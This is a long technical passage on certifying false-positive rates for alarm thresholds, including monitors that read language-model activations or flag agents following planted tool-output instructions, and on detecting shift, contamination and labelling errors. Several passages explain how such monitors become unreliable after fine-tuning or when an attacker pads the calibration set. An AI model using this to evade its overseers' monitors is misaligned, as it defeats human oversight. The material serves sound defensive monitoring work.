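Messages in a live deployment are not guaranteed to be exchangeable, as those in the shuffled archive were. Any change after calibration that makes the scores of new benign messages distinguishable from the old ones can invalidate the threshold. New users may write about subjects that the classifier scores as suspicious, and a new tool may produce output in a format that is new to the classifier. One such change, a switch of email archives, pushed Bista and colleagues' BERT filter to about twice its target rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* says that its guarantee holds only approximately when a robot attempts tasks that were absent from calibration.

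An update to the monitored model can have the same effect even if the company doesn't change the monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations. Most of them still worked after the model's weights were stored at lower precision, but fine-tuning a small set of parameters often made them unreliable. The fine-tuned model usually still contained the information the monitors needed but represented it differently. An operator can detect this kind of failure only by testing the monitor again, and the paper recommends doing so after any change to the weights. A new system prompt also changes the model's activations and replies, so a threshold set under the old prompt needs the same check.

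How the company chooses its calibration messages can break exchangeability before deployment. Suppose an earlier version of the alarm flagged the top 2% of benign messages, and the company calibrates only on the messages that version did not flag. The new threshold flags all of the top 2% and, on average, 1% of the rest, so its average false-positive rate is 2% + 0.98 × 1%, or 2.98%. If the company instead calibrates on messages that reviewers read and cleared, the calibration scores are unusually high, so the threshold is too high and will miss attacks.

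Undetected attacks in the calibration set also tend to raise the threshold. If five of the 999 messages are attacks that outscore every benign message, the tenth-highest score is the fifth-highest benign score, and the average false-positive rate falls to 0.50%. With ten such attacks, the rate is at most 0.1%, and the monitor flags only messages that score above the lowest-scoring of the ten.

Contamination of the calibration set by non-benign messages can raise the false-positive rate only if those messages score low. If a share ε of the calibration population is not benign, a threshold that flags a share α of that population flags at most α/(1 − ε) of its benign messages. With 5% contamination and a 1% target, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 1.05%. An attacker who could fill half the calibration set with low-scoring messages could nearly double the rate.

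### Bounds on the effect of a shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Let d be this distance between the old and new distributions of benign scores. "The score exceeds t" is one such event, so for any threshold t

P(new benign score > t) ≤ P(old benign score > t) + d

If the new messages are independent of the calibration set, the false-positive rate averaged over calibration sets is at most α + d. The same inequality raises a high-probability cap of α to α + d, with the same δ.

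At low targets, d can easily be larger than α. Suppose the target is 1%, and 2% of benign traffic comes from a new tool while the rest is unchanged. Then d is at most 2 percentage points and the bound is 3%. The actual rate can nearly reach the bound, since an alarm that flags everything the tool produces has a rate of 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or 2.98%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the bound in the same way and adds that estimating d is impractical without knowing the two densities. The bound is therefore more useful for reasoning about a possible change than for certifying a threshold after a change.

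*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) refines the bound for cases that differ in age or relevance. If the company gives each calibration message a fixed weight, the loss is at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, one for each message. Giving old messages less weight therefore helps when the traffic drifts gradually, though it leaves fewer effective calibration cases. The average guarantee still holds if the messages are exchangeable.

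A different bound works better at low targets. If no kind of benign message becomes more than B times as common, the false-positive rate can rise at most B-fold. With B = 3, the company can keep its average false-positive rate at 1% by calibrating for 0.33%, which gives K = 3. Capping the true rate at 1% with δ = 5% would require K = 1.

Ramos and colleagues describe how a shift after calibration affects the whole Beta distribution. If the calibration messages are i.i.d. and only the later messages change, the true rate on the old traffic still follows Beta(K, n − K + 1). Each value of that rate corresponds to a rate on the new traffic, so the shift changes the distribution without adding randomness.

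In their example, scores are the absolute values of normally distributed errors, and the errors become 10% larger after calibration. A 10% error rate then rises to about 13%. By the same calculation, a 1% rate almost doubles to 1.9%, and the 95th percentile for the company's calibration set rises from 1.57% to 2.8%. More calibration data from before the change would narrow the distribution around 1.9%, not 1%. To correct the threshold, the company would need to know how old rates correspond to new ones, which usually requires a sample of new benign scores. With such a sample, it could recalibrate directly.

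Wang's study suggests another remedy, choosing scores that change less. At a 1% target, detectors that compared each block with an average of earlier sessions flagged 9% to 19% of clean blocks, while those that compared it with the rest of its own session flagged about 1%. Even the best classifier flagged 2.5% when Wang calibrated it on data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of the 2016 blocks, it still caught 38% of the defects, so the change had affected the threshold more than the classifier's ability to rank blocks.

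### Reweighting the calibration set

Sometimes only the mix of messages changes. In the earlier example, the company's threshold flagged 0.5% of English messages and 3% of non-English messages, which made up 20% of the traffic. If non-English messages grow to 50% of the traffic, the overall rate becomes 1.75%, although nothing has changed within either group.

The company can correct for this by weighting each calibration message by how much more common its kind has become. English messages get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the others 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The alarm then goes off when

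(new message's weight + weights of calibration messages that score at least as high) / (new message's weight + all calibration weights) ≤ α

With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the weighted version restores the average guarantee when the weights are correct. A new message is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking, but the weights give the right probability for each position.

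Weighting makes the true rate more variable, because a few heavily weighted messages can determine the threshold. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives explicit high-probability bounds for this setting, in which the effective number of calibration cases is roughly n divided by the average weight of the most heavily weighted fraction α of the new traffic. For the company, that average is 2.5, so its 999 messages count as about 400.

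This is often better than an older method, which divides by the largest weight. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the population to 1%, and the error target is 5%. Its members have a weight of about 21, but the average over the most heavily weighted 5% of the population is only 5.2. A calibration set of 1,000 would count as about 190 cases instead of 48.

The company can estimate weights from unlabelled messages if it can tell old and new benign traffic apart from attacks, but small errors in the weights matter when the target false-positive rate is low. Pournaderi cites a result of Lei and Candès that limits the loss in the average guarantee to half the mean absolute error of the weights. With weights that average 1, a mean error of 0.02 could raise a 1% false-positive rate to 2%. Weighting cannot help with a tool that no calibration message used, because there are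 no messages to reweight.

### Certified thresholds on unseen groups

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often thresholds fail when the test cases come from new groups. They studied detectors that answer only when confident enough, and their budget limits the share of errors among accepted cases rather than the false-positive rate. Their thresholds, certified with δ = 10%, still depend on the same similarity between calibration and test data.

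The uncertified method accepted as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate on the calibration set within budget. In synthetic trials with 200 calibration cases and a 5% budget, it exceeded the budget 49% to 73% of the time. The certified methods put an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead. With random splits into calibration and test data, they exceeded the budget in none of 2,700 synthetic trials and in two of 3,000 trials on real scores. Many of these successes were trivial, because at strict budgets the certified methods often accepted no cases.

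Zhou and Wang also generated six groups with different error rates and score distributions, calibrated on three and tested on the other three. The two tighter certified methods exceeded their budgets in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when the groups were mixed at random. The lower end of that range, at a 5% budget, is compatible with δ. At a 10% budget, the exact binomial method failed in 27% of trials (95% interval 19% to 37%), too often for chance to explain.

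On real data, overruns rose to between 2% and 6%, still within δ, for detectors of AI-generated images facing unfamiliar generators. But for detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, overruns reached 18% to 26% with three of the four scoring methods. Much depended on which groups were missing from calibration. The image detector never exceeded a 20% budget when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always exceeded it when the test included all three.

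Calibrating each known group separately and deploying the strictest threshold reduced the synthetic overruns to between 0% and 7%. But at a 10% budget, this made the exact binomial method accept only 2% of cases instead of 62%. The precaution also has no guarantee for new groups, since a new group could be harder than all the known ones.

### Group rates and disputed surgical videos

Under either kind of guarantee, a group that makes up a share π of benign cases can have a false-positive rate as high as α/π. If 1% of the company's benign messages come from one customer, the monitor could flag every one of them and still have a true overall rate of 1%.

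Xiang and colleagues found a milder version of this in gallbladder surgery. Guidelines require a clear view of certain structures before the surgeon clips and cuts. The system analyzes the video and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. A confirmation corresponds to an alarm, and a video with an insufficient view corresponds to a benign case. Three experts rated each video. Of the 495 insufficient videos used for development, 135 were "disputed", meaning one of the three experts had judged the view sufficient.

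Xiang and colleagues fixed their thresholds, code and analysis before downloading the labels of 300 test videos. With the ordinary conformal threshold and a 10% target, the system wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos, or 10.5%. These errors included 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%) and 17 of the other 199 (9%). Their planned test supported an error rate above 10% among disputed videos (p = 0.037).

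That test treats the videos as independent. Later resampling of whole countries gave the disputed rate a 95% interval of 7% to 33%, which includes the target. The development data give firmer support, with disputed rates of 17% to 21% for three versions of the classifier. A high-probability cap on the overall rate hardly helped, and the disputed rates were still 17% to 18% for the two versions tested with it.

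A more accurate classifier may produce more false positives on disputed videos. Disputed videos look most like sufficient ones, so as a classifier improves, it first stops confirming the clearly insufficient ones. Calibration then lowers the threshold until the overall false-positive rate is back at 10%, and the additional errors fall on disputed videos. If 27% of insufficient videos are disputed and the rate among the others falls from 6% to 3%, the rate among disputed videos rises from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove that this happens under a simplified model of how experts vote, but their comparison of 11 classifiers was too uncertain to confirm it.

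Their remedy is a single threshold that passes a separate binomial test for every group they want to protect. The system could not choose a threshold by group during surgery, because nobody in the operating theatre can know whether experts would dispute a video, but the labels are available during calibration. The method does not need to divide δ among the groups, because one group requires the strictest threshold, and a cap can fail only if that group's test passes by mistake.

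On the test set, this certified rule wrongly confirmed 2 of 39 disputed videos. The 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 15%, so the result is consistent with the 10% cap but does not establish that the rule meets it. The rule confirmed only 10% of sufficient videos on time, compared with 35% for the ordinary threshold. A version that controlled each group's error rate only on average confirmed 18% on time and also wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos. However, when Xiang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the development data, that version exceeded at least one group's limit in 19% to 32% of calibrations, compared with less than 2% for the certified rule.

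The need for data may be a bigger obstacle than missed detections, because every protected group has to reach the minimum sample size on its own. At δ = 10%, a 1% cap requires at least 230 cases, so 135 disputed videos would be too few. If a group makes up 2% of the company's benign messages, a random sample would need about 11,500 benign messages, each with a known group, to include 230 from that group.

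Group caps still hold when only the proportions of the groups change, but an overall cap can fail. Disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient videos in development but only 16% in the test. Such a change by itself alters the overall rate without affecting the rate within either group.

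## Comparing realised false positives with the certified rate

Suppose the company's reviewers confirm 150 false alarms among 10,000 benign messages, a realised rate of 1.5% against a certified rate of 1%. The company can use a binomial interval computed from the deployment data to check whether this threshold's true rate is above 1%. To check whether the excess is evidence that the assumptions behind the certificate have failed, for example because the messages have changed since calibration, it needs the beta-binomial law. An unlucky calibration set can produce an excess even when those assumptions hold, and the beta-binomial law accounts for this.

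If the threshold is too low but the messages have not changed, the company can add the new benign scores to the old ones and set a better threshold from all 10,999. If the messages have changed, the old scores are out of date, and the company should calibrate on recent messages alone.

### Whether this threshold's true rate is above 1%

If the 10,000 benign messages are i.i.d., the company can test its own threshold the same way as the vendor's alarm, with a binomial interval that uses neither n nor K. For 150 false alarms in 10,000, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 1.27% to 1.76%. At a true rate of 1%, a count of 150 or more would occur in fewer than two in a million deployments. The company can conclude that its threshold flags more than 1% of the benign messages it now receives.

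That finding is compatible with both kinds of guarantee. With K = 10, 46% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-positive rate exceeds 1%, and even with K = 5, 2.9% of them do.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish this kind of interval from the range that the Beta law gives before any testing. Their memorisation test used 5,000 comparison passages and K = 5. For 95% of calibration sets of that size, the true rate lies between 0.032% and 0.205%. The range depends only on n and K, so two of their experiments had the same range despite thresholds of 0.95 and 0.0000089. For the company's original threshold, with K = 10, the range is 0.48% to 1.70%. Deployment data narrow the binomial interval without changing this range.

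### Whether the count contradicts the certificate's assumptions

Marques derives the beta-binomial law from exchangeability alone, so a false-positive count that is very improbable under the law is evidence that the old and new benign messages are not exchangeable.

With K = 10, the company expects 100 false alarms, and the probability of 150 or more is 7.8% even if the messages haven't changed, so a count of 150 is weak evidence of a shift. The count would have to reach 160 for the probability to fall to 5%. With K = 5, the company expects only 50 false alarms, and the probability of 150 or more is 0.12%, so the same count is strong evidence that an assumption has failed.

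Readers can reproduce both figures in a spreadsheet with the hypergeometric formula used earlier to choose K. For K = 10, the figure is the probability that the 159 highest of the 10,999 combined scores include at most nine calibration scores. For K = 5, it is the probability that the 154 highest include at most four calibration scores.

The next table keeps the realised rate at 1.5% and varies the length of the deployment.

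| Benign messages | False alarms | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of so many, K = 10 | Chance of so many, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.84% to 2.46% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.27% to 1.76% | 7.8% | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.43% to 1.58% | 7.0% | 0.08% |

More messages narrow the interval until the true rate is known almost exactly. But for K = 10 the probability levels off at 6.9%, the share of calibration sets whose threshold has a true rate above 1.5%. Even with a million more messages confirming a rate of 1.5%, the company could not tell a shift from an unlucky calibration set. If the rate had settled at 2% instead, the probability would have fallen to about 0.5%, so more data can distinguish the two when the excess is large enough.

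A larger calibration set makes the comparison more precise. With 9,999 calibration messages and K = 100, the probability of 150 or more false alarms in 10,000 messages is 0.07%.

The company can also look for a change within the deployment. Suppose that 50 of the 150 false alarms came from the first 5,000 benign messages and 100 from the next 5,000. The same threshold applied to both halves, so an unlucky calibration set cannot explain the difference. If the messages were exchangeable, the second half would contain 100 or more of the 150 false alarms in about one in 40,000 deployments. This comparison would miss a change that occurred before the deployment began.

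False alarms can be evidence of a shift even when the true rate may still be within the cap. With K = 5 and 110 false alarms in 10,000 messages, the binomial interval is 0.90% to 1.32%, so the company cannot conclude that the true rate exceeds 1%. But the company expected 50 false alarms, and the probability of 110 or more without a shift is 1.9%. Benign messages have probably begun to score higher, and most of the increase may fall within the margin that the cap left for bad luck.

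A tiny beta-binomial probability does not show why there were so many false positives. The traffic may have changed, but correlated messages, training examples in the calibration set or a rounding error in the code would also make large counts more common than the beta-binomial distribution predicts.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao used both calculations in an audit of monitors that read a language model's internal activations. The audit covers four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor flags high-stakes messages. In LASR, it predicts whether a model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will follow instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a web agent will fail a task in business software.

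For each setting, Gao chose the largest K that would cap the true rate at 5% and the largest that would cap it at 10%, both with δ = 5%. The upper bound in the table is the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution for that K. The realised rates come from the main activation monitor.

| Setting | Benign calibration cases | K and bound, 5% cap | Realised rate | K and bound, 10% cap | Realised rate |
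|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 1, 4.25% | 1.0% | 3, 8.84% | 2.0% |
| LASR | 372 | 12, 4.85% | 1.8% | 28, 9.87% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2, 4.66% | 0% | 5, 8.92% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | none | no alarm possible | none | no alarm possible |

On AgentDojo, the 10% threshold flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases (18.7%). The Clopper-Pearson interval is 10.6% to 29.3%, so the true rate is very probably above the cap. To check whether an unlucky threshold could explain this, Gao applied the beta-binomial law with n = 100, K = 5 and m = 75. Comparing 18.7% directly with the 8.92% bound would have ignored the chance variation in a test of only 75 cases. Under the beta-binomial law, the expected number of false alarms is 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017. Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions.

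That probability may overstate the evidence. Each AgentDojo case combines a user task with a planted instruction, so several cases can share a user task. Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing, which prevents leakage but also puts related cases in the same set. If cases with the same user task have similar scores, 75 cases carry less information than 75 independent ones, and a large count is less surprising than the formula implies.

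The excess also depended on the monitor and on how many attempts each case covered. A secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, flagged none of the 75 cases at the same cap. In the main analysis, a benign case could raise a false alarm on any of up to ten attempts at a task. Two other monitors, one based on visible text and the other combining text and activations, each flagged 20% of benign cases in that analysis. When Gao recalibrated them for a single attempt, they flagged 8.8% and 11.8% of 34 benign cases. Gao made this comparison after the test, and 34 cases are too few to show whether the mismatch had disappeared.

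On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor ranked cases fairly well, scoring a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 87% of the time. But the 23 benign calibration cases were too few for either cap, so the monitor could not raise an alarm. Gao records this result as an abstention. Reporting it as "0% false positives" would have made the monitor look like the best of the four.

The low false-positive rates in Models Under Pressure do not show that its threshold was too strict. With n = 69 and K = 3, the true rate averages 4.3% across calibration sets, but 16% of them give a rate below 2%. Low false-positive rates did not ensure good detection. The activation monitor caught 64.6% of high-stakes messages at the 10% cap, and at the 5% cap on AgentDojo it caught only two of 38 cases with a successful attack.

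The LASR result needed checking because 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set, and 52 of those were in Gao's calibration set. On the 762 new requests, the activation monitor's realised false-positive rates were 1.8% and 6.4%, both within their caps.

### Judging repeated experiments

Both guarantees describe what happens over many calibration sets, so researchers often test them by repeating the whole procedure. Each run should have its own calibration set. A company that measures one threshold's false-positive rate in each of 20 weeks has done one run, because the random error from the threshold's single calibration set affects all 20 weeks.

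A marginal guarantee applies to the mean realised rate over runs, which should be close to K/(n + 1), or below it if scores tie. In the company's case, with K = 10 and 10,000 test messages, the standard deviation is 0.33 percentage points for the realised rate in a single run and 0.07 points for the mean of 20 independent runs. A mean of 1.2% over those 20 runs would therefore be strong evidence against the guarantee, although 1.2% in one run is unremarkable.

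Under a high-probability guarantee, the share of runs whose true false-positive rate exceeds α should be no more than δ. The true rate is unknown outside simulations, so researchers usually substitute the realised rate on a test set, which biases the share. The table shows the effect for K = 5, where 2.9% of true rates exceed 1%.

| Benign test messages per run | Share of runs with a realised rate above 1% |
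|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% |

With 1,000 test messages, a valid procedure with δ = 5% would appear to fail slightly too often. With K = 10, the bias goes the other way, since 46% of true rates exceed 1% but only 41% of runs with 1,000 test messages have a realised rate above 1%. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing the observed share with the beta-binomial probability for their test size.

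Such comparisons also need enough runs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) tests a certificate for systems that answer only when confident. The certificate caps the loss on the cases they answer and, like the cap on false positives, may fail with probability δ. In simulations with δ = 10%, there were no violations in 150 runs that produced a certificate, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.98% on the violation rate.

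However, the 150 runs came from eight settings, and the pooled limit need not hold for each of them. Four had 30 runs each, and 30 runs without a violation give an upper limit of 9.5%, barely below δ. Another eight settings never produced a certificate, so they contributed no runs. Supporting δ = 5% in one setting would require at least 59 runs without a violation.

In one of 20 runs on a set of photographs, the loss Yu and Liu measured exceeded the target by 0.25 percentage points. They note that this does not by itself contradict their theorem, which concerns the loss in the whole population and allows that loss to exceed the target for some calibration sets.

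Suppose a researcher shuffles a fixed pool of benign messages, calibrates on some, tests on others, and repeats this 1,000 times. The shuffle guarantees exchangeability, so if no scores tie, the number of false alarms in each split follows the beta-binomial distribution whatever the pool contains. Adding more splits only estimates this known distribution more precisely. The experiment can reveal a bug in the code, but it cannot show that next month's messages will resemble the pool.

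The peculiarities of a test set shared between runs can shift the mean away from K/(n + 1), and overlapping calibration sets make the spread between runs too narrow. Both problems appeared in the email experiment by Bista and colleagues.

Splitting by message can also hide correlation, because messages from one user end up on both sides of the split. Keeping each user's messages together gives a better estimate of performance on new users. Similarly, when traffic changes over time, splitting by date gives a better estimate of performance on future traffic.

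### Counting benign cases and false alarms

Dividing false alarms by all traffic instead of by benign cases makes a monitor look better when attacks are common. Suppose a test includes 10,000 benign messages and 10,000 attacks, and the monitor raises 150 false alarms. Its false positive rate is 1.5%, which misses a 1% target, but dividing by all 20,000 messages gives 0.75%, which seems to meet it. Dividing by the number of alarms is also wrong, because it gives the share of alarms that are false.

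When one case includes several attempts, the denominator also depends on how the operator classifies cases with mixed outcomes. Gao's AgentDojo test had 82 usable cases. In 75 of them at least one attempt was harmless, and in 38 at least one attempt carried out the attack. The 31 cases with both outcomes counted in both groups. The 18.7% is the share of the 75 cases in which the monitor flagged at least one harmless attempt. It does not measure how often the monitor would flag a case in which every attempt was harmless.

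Reviewers may not read every alarm. Suppose the monitor raises 240 alarms, reviewers read a random half, and 75 of those 120 are false. The estimated total is 150 false alarms, with a standard error of about 7.5. Including this sampling error widens the approximate 95% interval for the true rate to 1.2–1.8%. If the reviewers instead start with the highest scores, they will probably read more attacks and fewer false alarms than in a random sample, so doubling their count will give too low a total. Without a random sample, finding 75 false alarms among the 120 read tells the company only that the total is between 75 and 195.

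Messages that raised no alarm also need some checking if attacks may be common. Reviewers can label a random sample of them to estimate how many of the rest are benign.

Small labelling errors can imitate a large excess. Suppose that 0.5% of the 10,000 messages labelled benign are really attacks, that the monitor catches 90% of attacks, and that its true false-positive rate is exactly 1%. The expected number of apparent false alarms is

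0.995 × 10,000 × 1% + 0.005 × 10,000 × 90% = 144.5

Nearly a third of these are correct alarms. A second reviewer could find most of the errors by rereading only the flagged messages, of which there are about 145. But a reviewer who knows which messages raised an alarm may be too ready to agree with the monitor. Mixing in some messages that raised no alarm, and hiding the scores, reduces that risk.

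If the calibration labels contain the same errors, the calibration and deployment sets come from the same mixture of benign messages and mislabelled attacks, and the attacks in the calibration set raise the threshold. The beta-binomial test remains valid for messages labelled benign, but the false-positive rate among truly benign messages will be lower. The test becomes unreliable if the company labels one set more carefully than the other.

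### Repeated looks at a live deployment

The binomial and beta-binomial tests are valid when the number of messages is fixed in advance. An operator who watches a live count and stops when it looks bad will too often find a problem that isn't there. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1% and the operator tests the accumulated data at the 5% level after each of 20 equal batches. The chance that at least one test rejects the 1% rate is about 25%, and it keeps rising with more tests.

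Anytime-valid tests remain valid however often the company checks the results. Dubey and Huo (2026) designed one in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* for question-answering systems that return a set of possible answers. They count a miss when the set omits the right answer. The company can use the same method by counting false alarms on benign messages instead.

The test keeps a running total that behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the false-positive rate exceeds a bound b. After benign message t, the wealth is

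Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Mₜ − b))

Here Mₜ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and λₜ is a stake between 0 and 1/b that the operator fixes before the message arrives. The expected wealth never grows as long as the probability of a false alarm is at most b. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δₑ is then at most δₑ, by a 1939 result of Jean Ville. The operator can check the wealth after every message and issue a warning as soon as it reaches 1/δₑ.

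Dubey and Huo set b to a certified upper bound on the true rate, not to the target. With K = 10, about 46% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1%. If the company tested against its 1% target, a long enough test with well-chosen stakes would issue a warning for nearly all of these sets, even though nothing had changed.

The company can instead set b to the 97.5th percentile of the Beta distribution, which the true rate exceeds for at most 2.5% of calibration sets. With δₑ = 2.5%, the test issues a warning when the wealth reaches 40. If benign messages keep the same distribution, the chance that the test ever issues a warning is at most 5%, the sum of the two error probabilities.

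For K = 10, the bound is 1.70%. A realised rate of 1.5% is below this, so the wealth tends to shrink, and more data at that rate will not produce a warning. For K = 5, the bound is 1.02%, which the same rate exceeds. If the operator had decided in advance to bet on a rate of 1.5%, with a stake of about 0.47, each false alarm would multiply the wealth by 1.47 and each silent benign message would multiply it by 0.995. After 150 false alarms and 9,850 silent messages, the wealth would be about 19,000. At that rate, it would reach the warning level after about 3,700 benign messages on average.

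This test cannot detect every shift. If the company's threshold had K = 10 and its true rate rose from 0.8% to 1.5%, the rate would still be below the certified bound of 1.70%. Dubey and Huo think the test should give no warning in such a case, because they want one only when the system exceeds that bound. An operator who wants to detect any change in the scores needs a different test.

Dubey and Huo tried their method on scores from a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions. After 500 questions, most simulated streams switched to a single subject, and a separate audit classified a switch as harmful if it pushed the miss rate above the bound. Within 5,000 questions, the test issued a warning in all 210 streams with a harmful switch and in none of the 222 streams with a harmless switch or no switch.

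Smaller shifts are harder to detect. In simulations with a bound of 10%, the test detected a rise in the miss rate to 12.3% within 5,000 cases in 60% of streams, and a rise to 14.6% or more in about 99%. When the miss rate equalled the bound, the test issued a warning in 2.1% of streams, within its 5% limit. When the scores changed in ways that caused no additional misses, Dubey and Huo's test reacted in 0.3% of streams, while a conformal test for any change in the scores reacted in 14% to 97%.

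Each recalibration creates another certificate that may be wrong. If the company recalibrated 100 times with independent data and a 5% failure probability each time, the chance of at least one certificate failing would be 99.4%. Dubey and Huo therefore divide one total failure probability among all the attempts, including those the operator discards. With a known maximum of 12 recalibrations, each can receive a twelfth of the total. If the number is unlimited, the shares can keep shrinking, starting with 61% for the first attempt, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The wealth carries over from one threshold to the next. An operator who resets it must also divide δₑ among the restarts.

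Dubey and Huo show that late labels are harmless for a fixed system if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes and the cases are independent. In alarm monitoring, the delays can depend on the outcomes, because reviewers may confirm a false alarm within an hour, while a silent message waits a week for its label or never gets one. If the company updated the wealth as labels arrived, the false alarms would come first and produce a spurious warning. To avoid this, the company can wait until reviewers have checked a whole day's alarms and then process all that day's messages in their original order. Counting missed attacks as silent benign messages only lowers the wealth, so the limit on unjustified warnings still holds.

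### What to report

A reader can repeat both fixed-sample tests if the operator reports the following items. The values are for the company's capped threshold.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One message |
| Calibration cases n and rank K | 999 and 5 |
| Certified rate α and failure probability δ | 1% and 5% (2.9% for this K) |
| Average rate K/(n + 1) | 0.5% |
| Benign test cases m | 10,000 |
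| False alarms | 150 |
| 95% binomial interval for the true rate | 1.27% to 1.76% |
| Beta-binomial probability of so many false alarms | 0.12% |

A report on a threshold with only the average guarantee should leave δ blank and state that the guarantee is marginal. Otherwise a reader may mistake α for an upper bound on the deployed threshold's true false-positive rate. If K is 0, the report should state that no threshold was available and omit the realised rate.

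The report should also say where the calibration and test cases came from, who judged them benign, and what share of the alarms and silent cases those people reviewed. If several cases come from the same user, session or task, the number of such groups matters as much as n and m, because both tests assume the cases are unrelated. The operator should also say whether m was fixed in advance. If the operator stopped counting because the false alarms looked excessive, the interval and the beta-binomial probability no longer have their stated meanings, and the operator should use an anytime-valid test instead.
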